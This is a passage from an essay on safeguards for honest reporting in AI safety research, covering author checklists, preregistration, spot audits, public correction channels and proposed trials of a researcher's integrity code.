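The same study gives some reason to think checklists can be useful. Of the 78 people who answered a survey afterwards, more than 70% found the assistant helpful, and 35 described specific changes they would make. But these were volunteers, and most users didn't answer. Authors who submitted a paper for a second check tended to write longer justifications, which could mean they had improved the paper or had just learned how to get better feedback from the assistant.

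Publishing checklist answers lets more people verify them. Since 2025, accepted papers at EMNLP have had to include their completed checklist as an appendix, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). This helps readers catch false answers that they can spot, such as one that gives a dead link, but it doesn't reveal tests that the authors never mention.

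Preregistration is the most promising remedy for unmentioned tests. But the detector's developers discovered the fifth condition during the search, so a plan listing only the first four wouldn't have revealed that it was left out. A red-teaming plan should therefore state the hours and access the red-teamers will have and include a promise to report whatever they find. Preregistration also helps when only part of a study has been published. Navaie registered his full study in advance, so readers of his ten-paper pilot can see how much work is still to come.

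The best evidence for preregistration is the gap between Registered Reports and ordinary papers in psychology, but that doesn't show what would happen in AI safety.

The random spot audits that Navaie wants conferences and funders to carry out wouldn't expose the missing condition on their own. An auditor who checked the selective paper would find 800 cases and 22 misses, exactly as reported. Finding the missing condition would require complete logs of every test run, which authors would have to keep from the start. Audits would also have to be fairly common. If a conference audited 5% of papers, an author who published one paper a year would expect an audit only once in 20 years, so the penalty for cheating would need to be severe.

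With a public correction channel, anyone could report an error in a paper, and the authors' reply would become part of the record. This doesn't depend on the authors being honest about their tests. A user who tried the detector on a few misleading omissions would soon notice that it fails on them and could report it. But somebody has to be using the method, and people who read only the original paper may never see the correction.

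Navaie hasn't tested any of these safeguards as part of his code, which he calls "not a validated intervention". He plans to compare papers that follow the recommended practices with similar papers that don't, looking at how well their results replicate and how often their authors correct errors. That comparison could make the code look more effective than it is, because careful researchers are more likely to follow it and would probably produce more reliable results anyway.

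Last, he proposes a trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory adopts the code for one group of projects and compares them with a control group. A conference could assign projects to the two groups by lottery and pay outsiders to re-test the methods in both, to find out whether the extra paperwork leads authors to report more of the failures that the outsiders find.
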